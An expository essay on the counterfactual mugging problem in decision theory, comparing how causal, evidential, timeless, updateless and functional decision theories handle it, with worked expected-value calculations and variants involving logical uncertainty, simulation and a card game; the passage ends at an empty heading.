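# Counterfactual Mugging, with a Coin and with a Mathematical Fact

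## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. A predictor tosses a coin, which falls tails, and asks the agent for a small sum of money. If the coin had fallen heads, the predictor would have given the agent a far larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Paying now gains the agent nothing, because the coin has already fallen tails. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay could expect to gain much more than one that would refuse. Updateless decision theory recommends paying because it follows the plan that looked best before the result was known, while the older causal and evidential decision theories recommend refusing. A later variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant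 digit of pi is even or odd.

### Nesov's version

The problem got its name and usual form from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov's predictor is Omega, a stock figure in that forum's puzzles. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that it came up tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict whether you would pay even if it never asks you to.

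Much of the rest of the post rules out easy answers. You know that Omega never lies, so you can't doubt that it tossed a coin or that it would have paid. Your decision changes nothing else in reality, so paying the $100 earns no goodwill and refusing brings no revenge. You will never meet Omega again, so paying now can't benefit you in a later round.

A story in the comments under the post shows why these conditions matter. A lottery sells tickets at $100 for a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets remain, one of which will win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. He picks the losing ticket and later asks for his $100 back. Some commenters felt that they would owe Bob the money. Others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect, and that nothing in the story ties the prize to your willingness to repay him. With Omega, you have no friendship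 to protect, and the $10,000 depended entirely on your willingness to pay.

Nesov does not specify how Omega makes its prediction. Several commenters supposed that it runs an exact copy of you, and asked how you could tell that you were not the copy. If you were, your payment would help to earn the $10,000. Nesov seems not to have meant the puzzle to depend on this possibility, since he stipulates that your choice alters nothing else in reality.

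Precommitment is not available in Nesov's problem, because Omega turns up after the toss and you had never heard of the game. To precommit is to act in advance to remove a later option or make it too expensive. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for its $100 and you refuse. Once you have signed, refusing on tails costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so you pay. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a stronger form, binding, in which you turn your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Hardly anyone disputes that someone who hears of Omega's game before the toss and can bind themselves to pay should do so.

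A postscript addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of the universe, and that branches carry different weights. If Omega's coin were a quantum device with even odds, a branch with the same weight as yours would contain someone with your memories who receives $10,000 because people like you pay. Paying would then look like part of a bargain with a real person. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that you don't care about the rest.

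The coin is therefore fair because you didn't know the result, even though physics had already settled it. According to one comment, the case for paying is the same whether Omega knows the result beforehand or foresees tails on a coin it won't toss for another thousand years, so long as the odds were even for you. A reply adds that Omega must not have let its foreknowledge influence the terms on which it bets. An Omega that played only when it foresaw tails would collect $100 from everyone who pays and never reward anybody.

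### The sum before the toss and after it

The usual way to rate an option under uncertainty is by its expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in and gives each a probability. It also gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(A) = U(O₁) × P(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Sₙ)

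where Oᵢ is the outcome of A in state Sᵢ. Nesov lets dollars stand for utility.

An act is something the agent does on one occasion, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent must act on only one observation, the request for money, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Coin falls heads | Coin falls tails | Expected value before the toss |
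|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The even odds in the last column are the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before it receives a given piece of information. When Omega announces tails, the agent revises these probabilities, and the results are its posterior. Since Omega never lies, the posterior is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Under the posterior, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

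If h is the probability of heads, the policy of paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. With the prior, h = 0.5, paying is worth $4,950; with the posterior, h = 0, it is worth −$100. The two policies break even at h = 1/101, a little under one per cent, so the coin does not have to be exactly fair for the prior to favour paying. People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about which value of h should guide someone who already knows that the coin fell tails.

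An agent that goes back to the prior may still refuse to pay. Suppose it keeps h = 0.5 but counts only what paying causes. Paying loses $100 if the coin fell tails and changes nothing if it fell heads, because on heads Omega acts on its prediction and the agent hands over nothing. The expected value of paying is then −$50. To get an expected value of $4,950, the agent must also treat the predicted payment and the actual one as a single choice, by thinking of itself as picking the rule that Omega consulted.

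### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two theories dominate the philosophical literature on rational choice. In one of them, causal decision theory, an agent rates an act by what it would cause. The agent holds fixed its probabilities for everything the act cannot influence, including the past.

In evidential decision theory, an agent rates an act by how good it expects things to be given that it performs the act. The agent replaces each P(S) in the formula above with P(S given A), so the act can count as evidence about things it cannot affect. The best act is then the one the agent would be happiest to learn it was going to perform.

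Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between causal and evidential decision theory to the kind of independence that the expected-utility formula requires. The formula makes sense only if the states are independent of the acts. A student who lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as fixed states, for example, will conclude that there is no point in studying. Causal theorists require causal independence and evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, though the difference hardly matters in most everyday decisions.

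It matters in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. In Schwarz's telling, a transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon scanned your brain and put the million in the blue box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. Her predictions are almost always right.

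A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the contents are already settled, and taking the other box as well adds £1,000 whatever the blue box holds. An evidential decision theorist who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction compares the average payoffs. Taking the blue box alone is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000. Taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes only the blue box. Schwarz reports more than fifty years of debate on the point, with no consensus in sight.

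In their standard forms, both theories start from the probabilities the agent holds when it chooses, which take into account everything it has observed. Such theories are called "updateful". An updateless agent instead picks the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it regardless of what it later observes.

### What the agent knows when it acts

Newcomb's problem is easily confused with counterfactual mugging because both feature a predictor that rewards people for what they would do. In Newcomb's problem, however, the blue box is still shut when you choose. Someone who takes only that box can expect to find a million inside, because earlier players who did so nearly always found the million.

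Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) defends the possibility of genuine choice in a deterministic universe, set out a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates you looking at a million dollars in the large box, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated you takes that box alone. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that you should leave the extra $1,000 even when you can see the million.

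Drescher imagines wanting a deterministic universe's state a billion years ago to be one from which the laws of physics lead to his right hand being up today. He need only raise his hand. This doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he has acted sensibly for the sake of a fact about it. He thinks you can likewise leave the $1,000 for the sake of a million that you can already see. He admitted that this conclusion is shocking and that a short talk could not establish it, and he had no worked-out theory of the "would be, if" relation the conclusion depends on.

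Schwarz found that many of his students who took one box in the ordinary problem came to agree that the same reasoning applied to the transparent one. The evidential argument for taking one box does not apply there, because once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the payment comes after the reward. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can reliably read intentions offers him a lift into town for a sum he can hand over only on arrival, but she will drive off if she foresees that he won't pay. Once he is safely in town, paying gets him nothing further. However, he knows that he has already benefited, and that he did so because he is someone who pays, since the driver would otherwise have left him in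 the desert.

An agent whom Omega asks for money knows that it didn't receive the $10,000 and that no choice it makes can change that. Among the people Omega asks, those who refuse always end up $100 ahead of those who pay. Payers come out ahead only if we also count the people for whom the coin fell heads, and the agent knows it is not one of them. This makes counterfactual mugging a harder test of the idea that one should act as one would have wished to commit oneself to acting than the hitchhiker's case or either form of Newcomb's problem, where the person who gives something up can also be the one who benefits.

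### Earlier versions

Drescher had already described a similar case, as he pointed out on LessWrong after Nesov's post appeared. Section 6.3 of his book *Good and Real* discusses a "dual-simulation" version of Newcomb's problem in which the large box turns out to be empty, and he argues that it is still rational to forgo the $1,000. He says the two cases are alike at their core, because in both an agent that knows how a random event went gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger reward it would have received if the event had gone differently. Both writers defend this sacrifice by using the event's original odds. Both also observe that it is easier to justify if the event is a quantum one under many-worlds, because the original odds then correspond to something physical.

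Drescher thought Nesov's version was better than his own because his needs two simulations and requires the agent to deduce how the coin fell. In Nesov's version, Omega tells the agent the result.

Another precursor comes from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a report of von Korff's ideas that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran published in 2007. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions now, so as to maximise current expected utility, and then stick to the plan. If gods and beggars are both reasonably common, a traveller who follows the rule gives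 the penny.

The comment says that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but this gets the order wrong, because Easwaran's report is two years older than Nesov's post. The problems also differ in that Korff's traveller walks the road every day, while Nesov's problem has a single meeting. Korff remarked that if people could get food in no other way, everyone would see the generous prospering and generosity would spread. This can't happen in Nesov's problem because the meeting is never repeated.

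The comment also credits Korff with an "algorithmic version", but this version concerns several agents who all follow his rule, and it doesn't replace the coin with a mathematical fact. Two such agents should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each knows that the other follows the rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

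### Uncertainty about mathematics

Replacing the coin with a fact about pi calls for a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. It seems natural to assign a probability of one half to the googolth digit of pi (the one in position 10¹⁰⁰) being odd, but the definition of pi already fixes that digit. Someone who knows the definition is missing only a calculation, not a fact about the world. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski define logical uncertainty as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs.

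The comments under Nesov's post include an everyday example. Children use a counting-out rhyme to decide who gets the biscuit. The number of words in the rhyme fixes the result, but for a child who has never counted them, the rhyme works as well as a coin toss. Once the child has counted the words, the result is no longer random for that child, even though nothing else has changed.

Standard probability theory assumes that all such calculations are already done. To learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, an agent must know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. The theory therefore treats the agent as logically omniscient, meaning that the agent gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. Such an agent can change its mind when it observes something new, but it can never do so just by thinking for longer,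 as people do when they calculate a digit of pi.

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, that person would have to compute the digit first, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. Ian Hacking took up the question and called it "entirely general" because it concerns logical consequence itself, not just pi.

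Simply assigning a probability of 0.5 to each parity of the digit leads to trouble, as Bloom and Demski show. Either "the digit is even" or "the digit is odd" is false, and the false statement contradicts the rest of arithmetic. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that you will win $1 billion by betting on the digit. If you give the false statement a probability of one half, you seem to have a one-half chance of winning $1 billion and ought to pay up to $500 million for the bet, which nobody would do. So an agent that gives some probability to a false mathematical statement can't draw every consequence from it, and needs some account of where to stop.

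Bloom and Demski point out that coins raise a milder form of the same worry. Given the air currents and the muscles of the hand, a coin that landed heads was never going to land tails, but people can still picture it landing tails and talk comfortably about what would have happened. A world in which the googolth digit of pi has the other parity is much harder to picture.

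## What the main decision theories recommend

When the mugging uses a coin, the agent can imagine either result without contradiction, and a short calculation gives each theory's recommendation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the leading theories into a common format so that their calculations are easy to compare. For each available act, the agent imagines a case in which it performs that act and estimates the case's expected value. It then performs the act with the highest expected value. The theories differ only in how the agent should construct the imagined cases.

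### Causal and evidential decision theory

An evidential agent that has observed x rates an act a by

E(V | observation = x, act = a)

which is the average value V of the outcome over all the worlds where the agent both observes x and does a. A causal agent uses

E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causation with graphs in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The operation do(act = a) sets the act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, setting the act to "take one box" changes the agent's winnings but not the contents of the blue box.

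Causal and evidential decision theory both calculate expected value given what the agent has observed. When Omega announces tails and asks for $100, the worlds where the coin fell heads no longer count toward the average. In the remaining worlds, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so both theories recommend refusing.

An evidential agent refuses to pay Omega, although in Newcomb's problem it gives up the extra £1,000 because doing so is good news about the blue box. Paying Omega is likewise evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but that prediction earns money only if the coin fell heads, and the agent now gives heads a probability of 0.

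According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, if Omega keeps coming back, causal decision theory also seems to recommend paying, since paying now makes a later $10,000 more likely. This argument assumes that Omega bases its later predictions on what the agent does now, and it doesn't apply to Nesov's version of the problem, which excludes later rounds.

### Timeless decision theory

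Yudkowsky had earlier tried to repair causal decision theory by changing what the agent thinks it is choosing. In the theory he set out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent represents itself as a computation in a causal network that also includes other computations correlated with its own. It then works out what would follow from each possible output of its computation.

Newcomb's problem shows why it helps to treat a choice as the output of a computation, as timeless decision theory does. The post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) points out that a causal agent's calculation treats the act of taking both boxes as unconnected to the agent's source code, even though Omega based its prediction on an earlier state of that code. When a timeless agent imagines its computation producing a different choice, it also imagines a different prediction,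 so it takes one box.

Yudkowsky reported in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) that his theory didn't recommend paying in counterfactual mugging, even though Omega's prediction there also depends on the agent's computation. His version of the offer has stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought "yes" was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one that an agent would not want to reprogram itself to change. An agent that expected many such offers would turn itself into one that pays.

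By the time Omega asks for payment, the agent knows how the coin fell and therefore that it won't get the million. Linking the choice to the prediction doesn't help if Omega pays only in worlds the agent has already ruled out. Yudkowsky wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know the result and then carry out that decision. He had no general algorithm for this, and no formal way to say how a decision made in one state of knowledge should depend on the decision he would make in another.

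According to the same post, timeless decision theory works only when other agents' decisions depend solely on the agent's own choice in that case. Omega meets this condition, so the difficulty must have another source.

Yudkowsky counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that timeless decision theory solved, even though the traveller already knows he is safely in town when he decides whether to pay, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging already knows how the coin fell. Yet the wiki entry describes the theory's answer to counterfactual mugging as one that "seems undefined". The difference may be that a driver who reads intentions perfectly never brings a refuser into town, so a traveller can't both be in town and refuse. Omega asks payers and refusers alike whenever the coin falls tails, so nothing the agent has observed conflicts with refusing.

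### Updateless decision theory

A few weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai proposed a theory that recommends paying, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y.

Dai treats each possible universe as a program that runs S. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X gets Y, and so does a program that uses a different routine that always gives the same answers as S. The agent assigns a utility to each way these programs might run. For every possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run if S returned that output on X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai assumes that the agent can estimate these consequences when it can't compute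 them exactly.

Counterfactual mugging takes only a few lines of code in Dai's post. With the sides of the coin swapped to match Nesov's version, the program works as follows:

- The agent starts with $100.
- If the coin falls tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100".
- If the coin falls heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

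Each side of the coin has a weight of one half. If Omega predicts perfectly, returning "give $100" leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 more on average.

Written for a policy π, the updateless rule is to maximise

EU(π) = P(w₁) × U(π in w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × U(π in wₙ)

Here P is the prior, and w₁ to wₙ are all the worlds the agent considered possible at the start. The sum still includes worlds that the agent's later observations rule out.

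An updateless agent still uses what it sees. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones, where the agent must state the probability of red before each draw. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, the agent's next answer is 4/9, the same as that of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. The agent can disregard worlds where the first ball was white, because they never run its program with this history as input, so its answer doesn't affect them. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world contains a prediction of what the agent does on tails, so its answer on tails does affect the heads world.

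Dai's original rule picks the best output for the one input the agent has received. That can go wrong when copies of the agent receive different inputs. Suppose two copies sit in separate rooms, one seeing "1" and the other "2". Each must answer A or B, and they win $10 if their answers differ. A copy that considers only its answer to "1" has to guess what it would answer to "2", and the other copy has the same problem. In February 2010 Dai revised the rule so that the agent chooses the whole map from observations to acts. Both copies can then settle on a map such as "A on 1, B on 2", as long as they break ties in the same way. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for money after only one of the possible observations, so both versions of UDT pay.

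UDT is still more a family of proposals than a finished theory. The post *SUDT*, which offers a simplified version for working through examples, calls it "somewhat underspecified". Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a close relative in academic philosophy. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, explains that Meacham's agent chooses a strategy that covers every decision it could face. It weighs the outcomes by its initial credences, the probabilities it ought to have if it had no evidence. The agent pays Omega if those credences lead it to treat the coin as fair.

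### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), also has the agent choose the output of a computation. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's model of the world, their formula is

E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

where FDT(x) is the output of the agent's decision function when it observes x. The agent sets this output to a and recalculates everything that depends on it, including other people's accurate predictions of it.

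Unlike the causal formula, this one has no "observation = x" after the bar. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a causal agent responds to an observation by conditioning on it, while a functional agent responds by changing which variable it sets. If the functional agent sees x, it chooses the value of FDT(x), and if it sees y, it chooses the value of FDT(y). Either way, it does not discard the worlds where it would have seen something else.

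They work through Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using dollars and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. For an agent looking at a full box, the expected value is about $990,000 for leaving the extra $1,000 and about $11,000 for taking it. These totals include worlds where the box is empty. One formula in the example lists the full box as an observation, but this looks like a slip, since both the explanation and the calculation that follows leave it out.

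In the coin case, a functional agent uses the formula to choose its output on hearing "tails". Choosing "pay" costs $100 in the tails world and makes Omega predict payment in the heads world. The agent still uses the coin's prior odds, so the expected value of paying is again $4,950, and the agent pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a mathematical function's output. In counterfactual mugging, the agent needs only the link between its own response and Omega's prediction of it, which is part of the problem's setup.

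### Two changes to the calculation

UDT and FDT differ from causal decision theory in two ways. The agent evaluates a rule for responding to observations instead of a single act, and it leaves its current observation out of the calculation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed to act in advance.

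An ordinary causal graph of the problem has one node each for the coin, the prediction, the act and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each of these variables, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule. The mechanism behind the prediction depends on that rule, because an accurate predictor has to track how the agent would respond.

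MacDermott and colleagues use the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but their point carries over to the coin:

- A causal agent that sets its act and conditions on tails values paying at −$100.
- If it sets its decision rule but still conditions on tails, paying is still worth −$100. The rule does affect Omega's prediction, but on tails the prediction earns nothing.
- If it sets only its act but stops conditioning on tails, paying is worth −$50, because setting the act leaves the prediction unchanged.
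- If it sets its decision rule and doesn't condition on tails, paying is worth $4,950.

An evidential agent gains even less from making only the second change. The agent pays the $100 only if the coin lands tails, so conditioning on paying reintroduces the information that it landed tails, and paying is still worth −$100.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories into six types by whether they are updateful and by the kind of dependence they count. An evidential theory counts correlations, a causal one counts physical causes, and a functional one also counts logical links, such as the link between two copies of a program. The table shows what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, and adds what its formula implies for the coin.

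| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Act, given the observation | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Causal | Act, given the observation | Two boxes | Betray | Refuse |
| Updateful functional | Act, given the observation | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless evidential | Decision rule | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
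| Updateless causal | Decision rule | One box | Betray | Pay |
| Functional (FDT) | Decision rule | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

The last column depends only on whether the theory is updateless, so someone who has settled on an answer to Newcomb's problem may still have to decide whether to pay Omega after the coin toss. For example, an evidential theorist and a functional theorist can agree to take one box but disagree about whether to pay.

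Dai's UDT is hard to place in the table. MacDermott and colleagues report that Dai intended it to be evidential, but they think it relies on a kind of dependence closer to FDT's. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition that would settle the matter.

An updateless causal agent pays only if its decision rule is a physical cause of the prediction. This condition is easily met if Omega examined the agent's brain or source code. Barnett, who defends a causal theory of this type, identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding, which for a computer program would be its original source code. If Omega instead worked out the agent's behaviour from the state of the universe long before the agent existed, the policy could not have caused the prediction, and on Barnett's definition paying would have an expected value of −$50 under the prior.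 A functional agent would still pay, because the prediction would still match the output of its decision function.

### How accurate Omega has to be

So far Omega has never made a mistake. Suppose now that it predicts correctly with probability q, for payers and refusers alike. Call the payment c and the reward R. By the prior, an agent with the policy of paying expects

0.5 × q × R − 0.5 × c

An agent with the policy of refusing expects

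0.5 × (1 − q) × R

because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer and rewards it on heads. Paying is better when

q > 0.5 + c/(2R)

With $100 and $10,000 at stake, paying has the higher expected value when Omega's accuracy, q, is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At q = 0.6, the expected value is $2,950 for paying and $2,000 for refusing. At q = 0.99, the figures are $4,900 and $50. With Yudkowsky's stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.5005.

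If Omega's accuracy differs between payers and refusers, whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much more often Omega predicts payment from payers than from refusers. At even odds, this gap has to exceed c/R, which is one percentage point for Nesov's stakes. Dai makes the same point without a figure, saying that paying must make the right prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". If Omega predicted payment from 90 per cent of payers and 89.5 per cent of refusers, it would be right about most payers, but the gap would be too small to justify paying.

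Accuracy makes no difference to an agent that updates on tails, which loses $100 by paying however good Omega is.

### If Omega predicts by simulation

Some of Nesov's first commenters suspected that the agent might be a copy that Omega is running. An agent that might be such a copy may have a reason to pay even if it follows causal decision theory.

Suppose Omega tosses the coin first. If it lands tails, Omega asks the real agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent being told that the coin landed tails, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulated one pays. An agent that hears "tails" can't tell whether it is real or simulated. It therefore can't be certain that the coin landed tails, because if it is simulated, the coin landed heads.

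Let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares about the real person's money. If it is the simulation, paying causes the real person to gain $10,000. If it is the real person, paying costs $100. So paying is worth

s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100

The expected value of paying is positive when s is greater than 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. The break-even point is the same as for the probability of heads, because here being the simulation means the coin fell heads. If s is one half, paying is worth $4,950, the same as for an updateless agent.

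Suppose a causal agent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Omega predicts by simulation. The real agent hears the request whenever the coin falls tails, while a simulation hears it only if the coin falls heads and Omega runs one. Given the request, the probability s of being a simulation is 0.02/1.02, just under 2 per cent, which is enough for the agent to pay. Anyone who wants the puzzle to separate causal from updateless reasoning therefore has to rule out simulation firmly.

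The argument assumes that the simulation has experiences the agent can't tell apart from its own. The simulation must also care about the real person's money, since a selfish simulation that will vanish when the prediction is finished gains nothing from the $10,000. And Omega must lie to the simulation by telling it that the coin fell tails when it fell heads.

Counting simulations can also make an agent pay when paying loses money on average. Suppose Omega asks for $150 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. On heads it runs two simulations, and it gives the reward if both of them pay. By the prior, paying loses $25 on average. But an agent that considers itself equally likely to be the real person or either simulation sets s at two thirds. If it expects the other simulation to pay, it values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $150, or about $17, so it pays. Its mistake is to count the full $100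 once for each simulation, although Omega gives the reward only once.

The argument fails completely if Omega predicts without simulating. It might study the agent's brain or prove a theorem about its source code. Then s is 0, and a causal agent again expects paying only to lose it $100. An updateless agent still pays, because its reasoning depends only on the prediction matching what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that may differ in design but give the same answer to the same sum.

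### Keeping a secret at cards

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more everyday equivalent of counterfactual mugging that needs no Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low.

Bob also has money at stake. He loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really believes that the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is

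(1 − b) × p² + b × (1 − p)²

This is smallest when p = b, so Bob does best to state his true belief.

Alice plays only once, and her card is low. Bob can't see her face from the next room, but he is good at working out how she thinks. If she shows him the card, he will say p = 0 and she will lose nothing. If Alice updates on her card, she will show it, whether she reasons causally or evidentially, because no other act can do better.

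If Alice is someone who shows low cards, though, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high. He will then say p = 1, and she will lose a dollar. If she never shows her card, he learns nothing from her silence and says p = 0.5, which costs her 25 cents.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
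| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the deal, Alice would choose never to show a card. Once she sees that her card is low, keeping to this policy costs her 25 cents and brings her no benefit, just as paying Omega does on tails. If her card had been high, the same policy would have saved her 75 cents. Demski and Garrabrant treat the two problems as equivalent, and UDT recommends that Alice keep her low card hidden.

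Bob's insight into Alice plays the same role as Omega's accuracy. If his opinion of her didn't depend on her policy, hiding a low card wouldn't protect her when she held a high one, so she would do better to show the low card.

People face a similar choice whenever silence can reveal something. If a company denies every false rumour of a takeover, its refusal to comment on a true one confirms it. To keep a real takeover secret, the company must also refuse to comment on false rumours, even when a denial would help it that day.

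## The arguments for and against paying

Each theory's formula already assumes either that the odds from before the toss still count or that they don't, so working out what each theory recommends doesn't settle whether to pay Omega.

### The best policy in advance

The simplest argument for paying has two premises:

1. By the odds before the toss, paying is the better policy. It is worth $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing.
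2. An agent should carry out the policy that was best by those odds, even after it learns the result.

The arithmetic in premise 1 is correct, but Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it could not have compared the policies beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant concede that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, which no real person can do. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), avoids this problem. An agent that follows it needs no foresight, plans or willpower, because it does the whole calculation when the decision comes up. It uses its initial credences, and "in advance" refers to those credences rather than to the time of the calculation.

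Premise 2 is more controversial. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) defend it by arguing that an agent that chooses among policies can always behave like an updateful agent if that is the best policy, while an updateful agent can't always behave like a policy-chooser. They conclude that whenever the two methods recommend different acts, the policy-chooser does better.

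However, the agent that chooses a policy does better only when judged by the probabilities before the coin toss. The average of $4,950 includes the payoff from heads, and the dispute is about whether that payoff should still count once the agent knows the coin landed tails. The claim that rational agents choose policies rather than acts is not enough to justify paying, since an agent that chooses a policy but conditions on tails still refuses. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy makes a difference to an agent that conditions on what it has observed.

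On LessWrong, defenders of paying deny that their argument is circular. They say we think about decision theory now to guide later choices. Someone reading about Omega today hasn't met it yet, so both sides of the coin are still possible and paying is the better plan. Even a reader who normally updates on everything can see this. Critics reply that we can just as well imagine that Omega has already asked, before we could prepare. The defence gives a good reason to prepare for Omega, which hardly anyone disputed, but it doesn't show what an unprepared person should do.

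A side bet would turn the payer's average gain into a certain one. Suppose a payer can bet $5,050 at even odds on tails before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the payer receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, for a net gain of $4,950. If it lands tails, the payer wins $5,050 and gives Omega $100, which also nets $4,950. Whatever bet a refuser makes on the coin, a payer can choose one that leaves the payer $4,950 ahead of the refuser however the coin lands. But the payer has to know about Omega's game before the toss, and anyone who knows that much could simply precommit to paying.

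### MacAskill and Demski on measuring success

The philosopher William MacAskill questioned the use of the prior in an informal note, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Demski had commented on a draft that functional decision theory is supposed to do well by expected utility under the prior for the problem at hand. MacAskill found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this criterion. He didn't find the criterion compelling, and he doubted that the theory did well by it.

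MacAskill's example is a choice between an avocado sandwich and a hummus one. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that choosing avocado does best according to your prior, but that you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replied that we should use the prior to rate policies, and that the best policy is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Suppose the prior gives a 70 per cent chance that you will prefer avocado, and that a sandwich is worth 1 if you prefer it and 0 if you don't. Always taking avocado is then worth 0.7, while tasting both and taking the one you prefer is worth 1. Ordinary updating leads to the same choice in this case. Demski said the paper left the criterion out because it concentrated on cases where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear what expected utility by the prior means,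 and because he thought UDT illustrated the idea more concretely.

This deals with the sandwiches, but not with MacAskill's complaint that the criterion isn't compelling. When Omega asks for money, the best policy under the prior is to pay, while ordinary updating favors refusing. A critic who measures success by the updated probabilities will say that the payer has wasted $100.

Meacham considers a similar objection to his own theory. The objection is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He thinks this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes. In his view, we justify a decision rule by showing that it gives intuitively correct advice. That test is little help with the coin version, because people have different intuitions about whether to pay Omega.

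### Would a refuser want to change?

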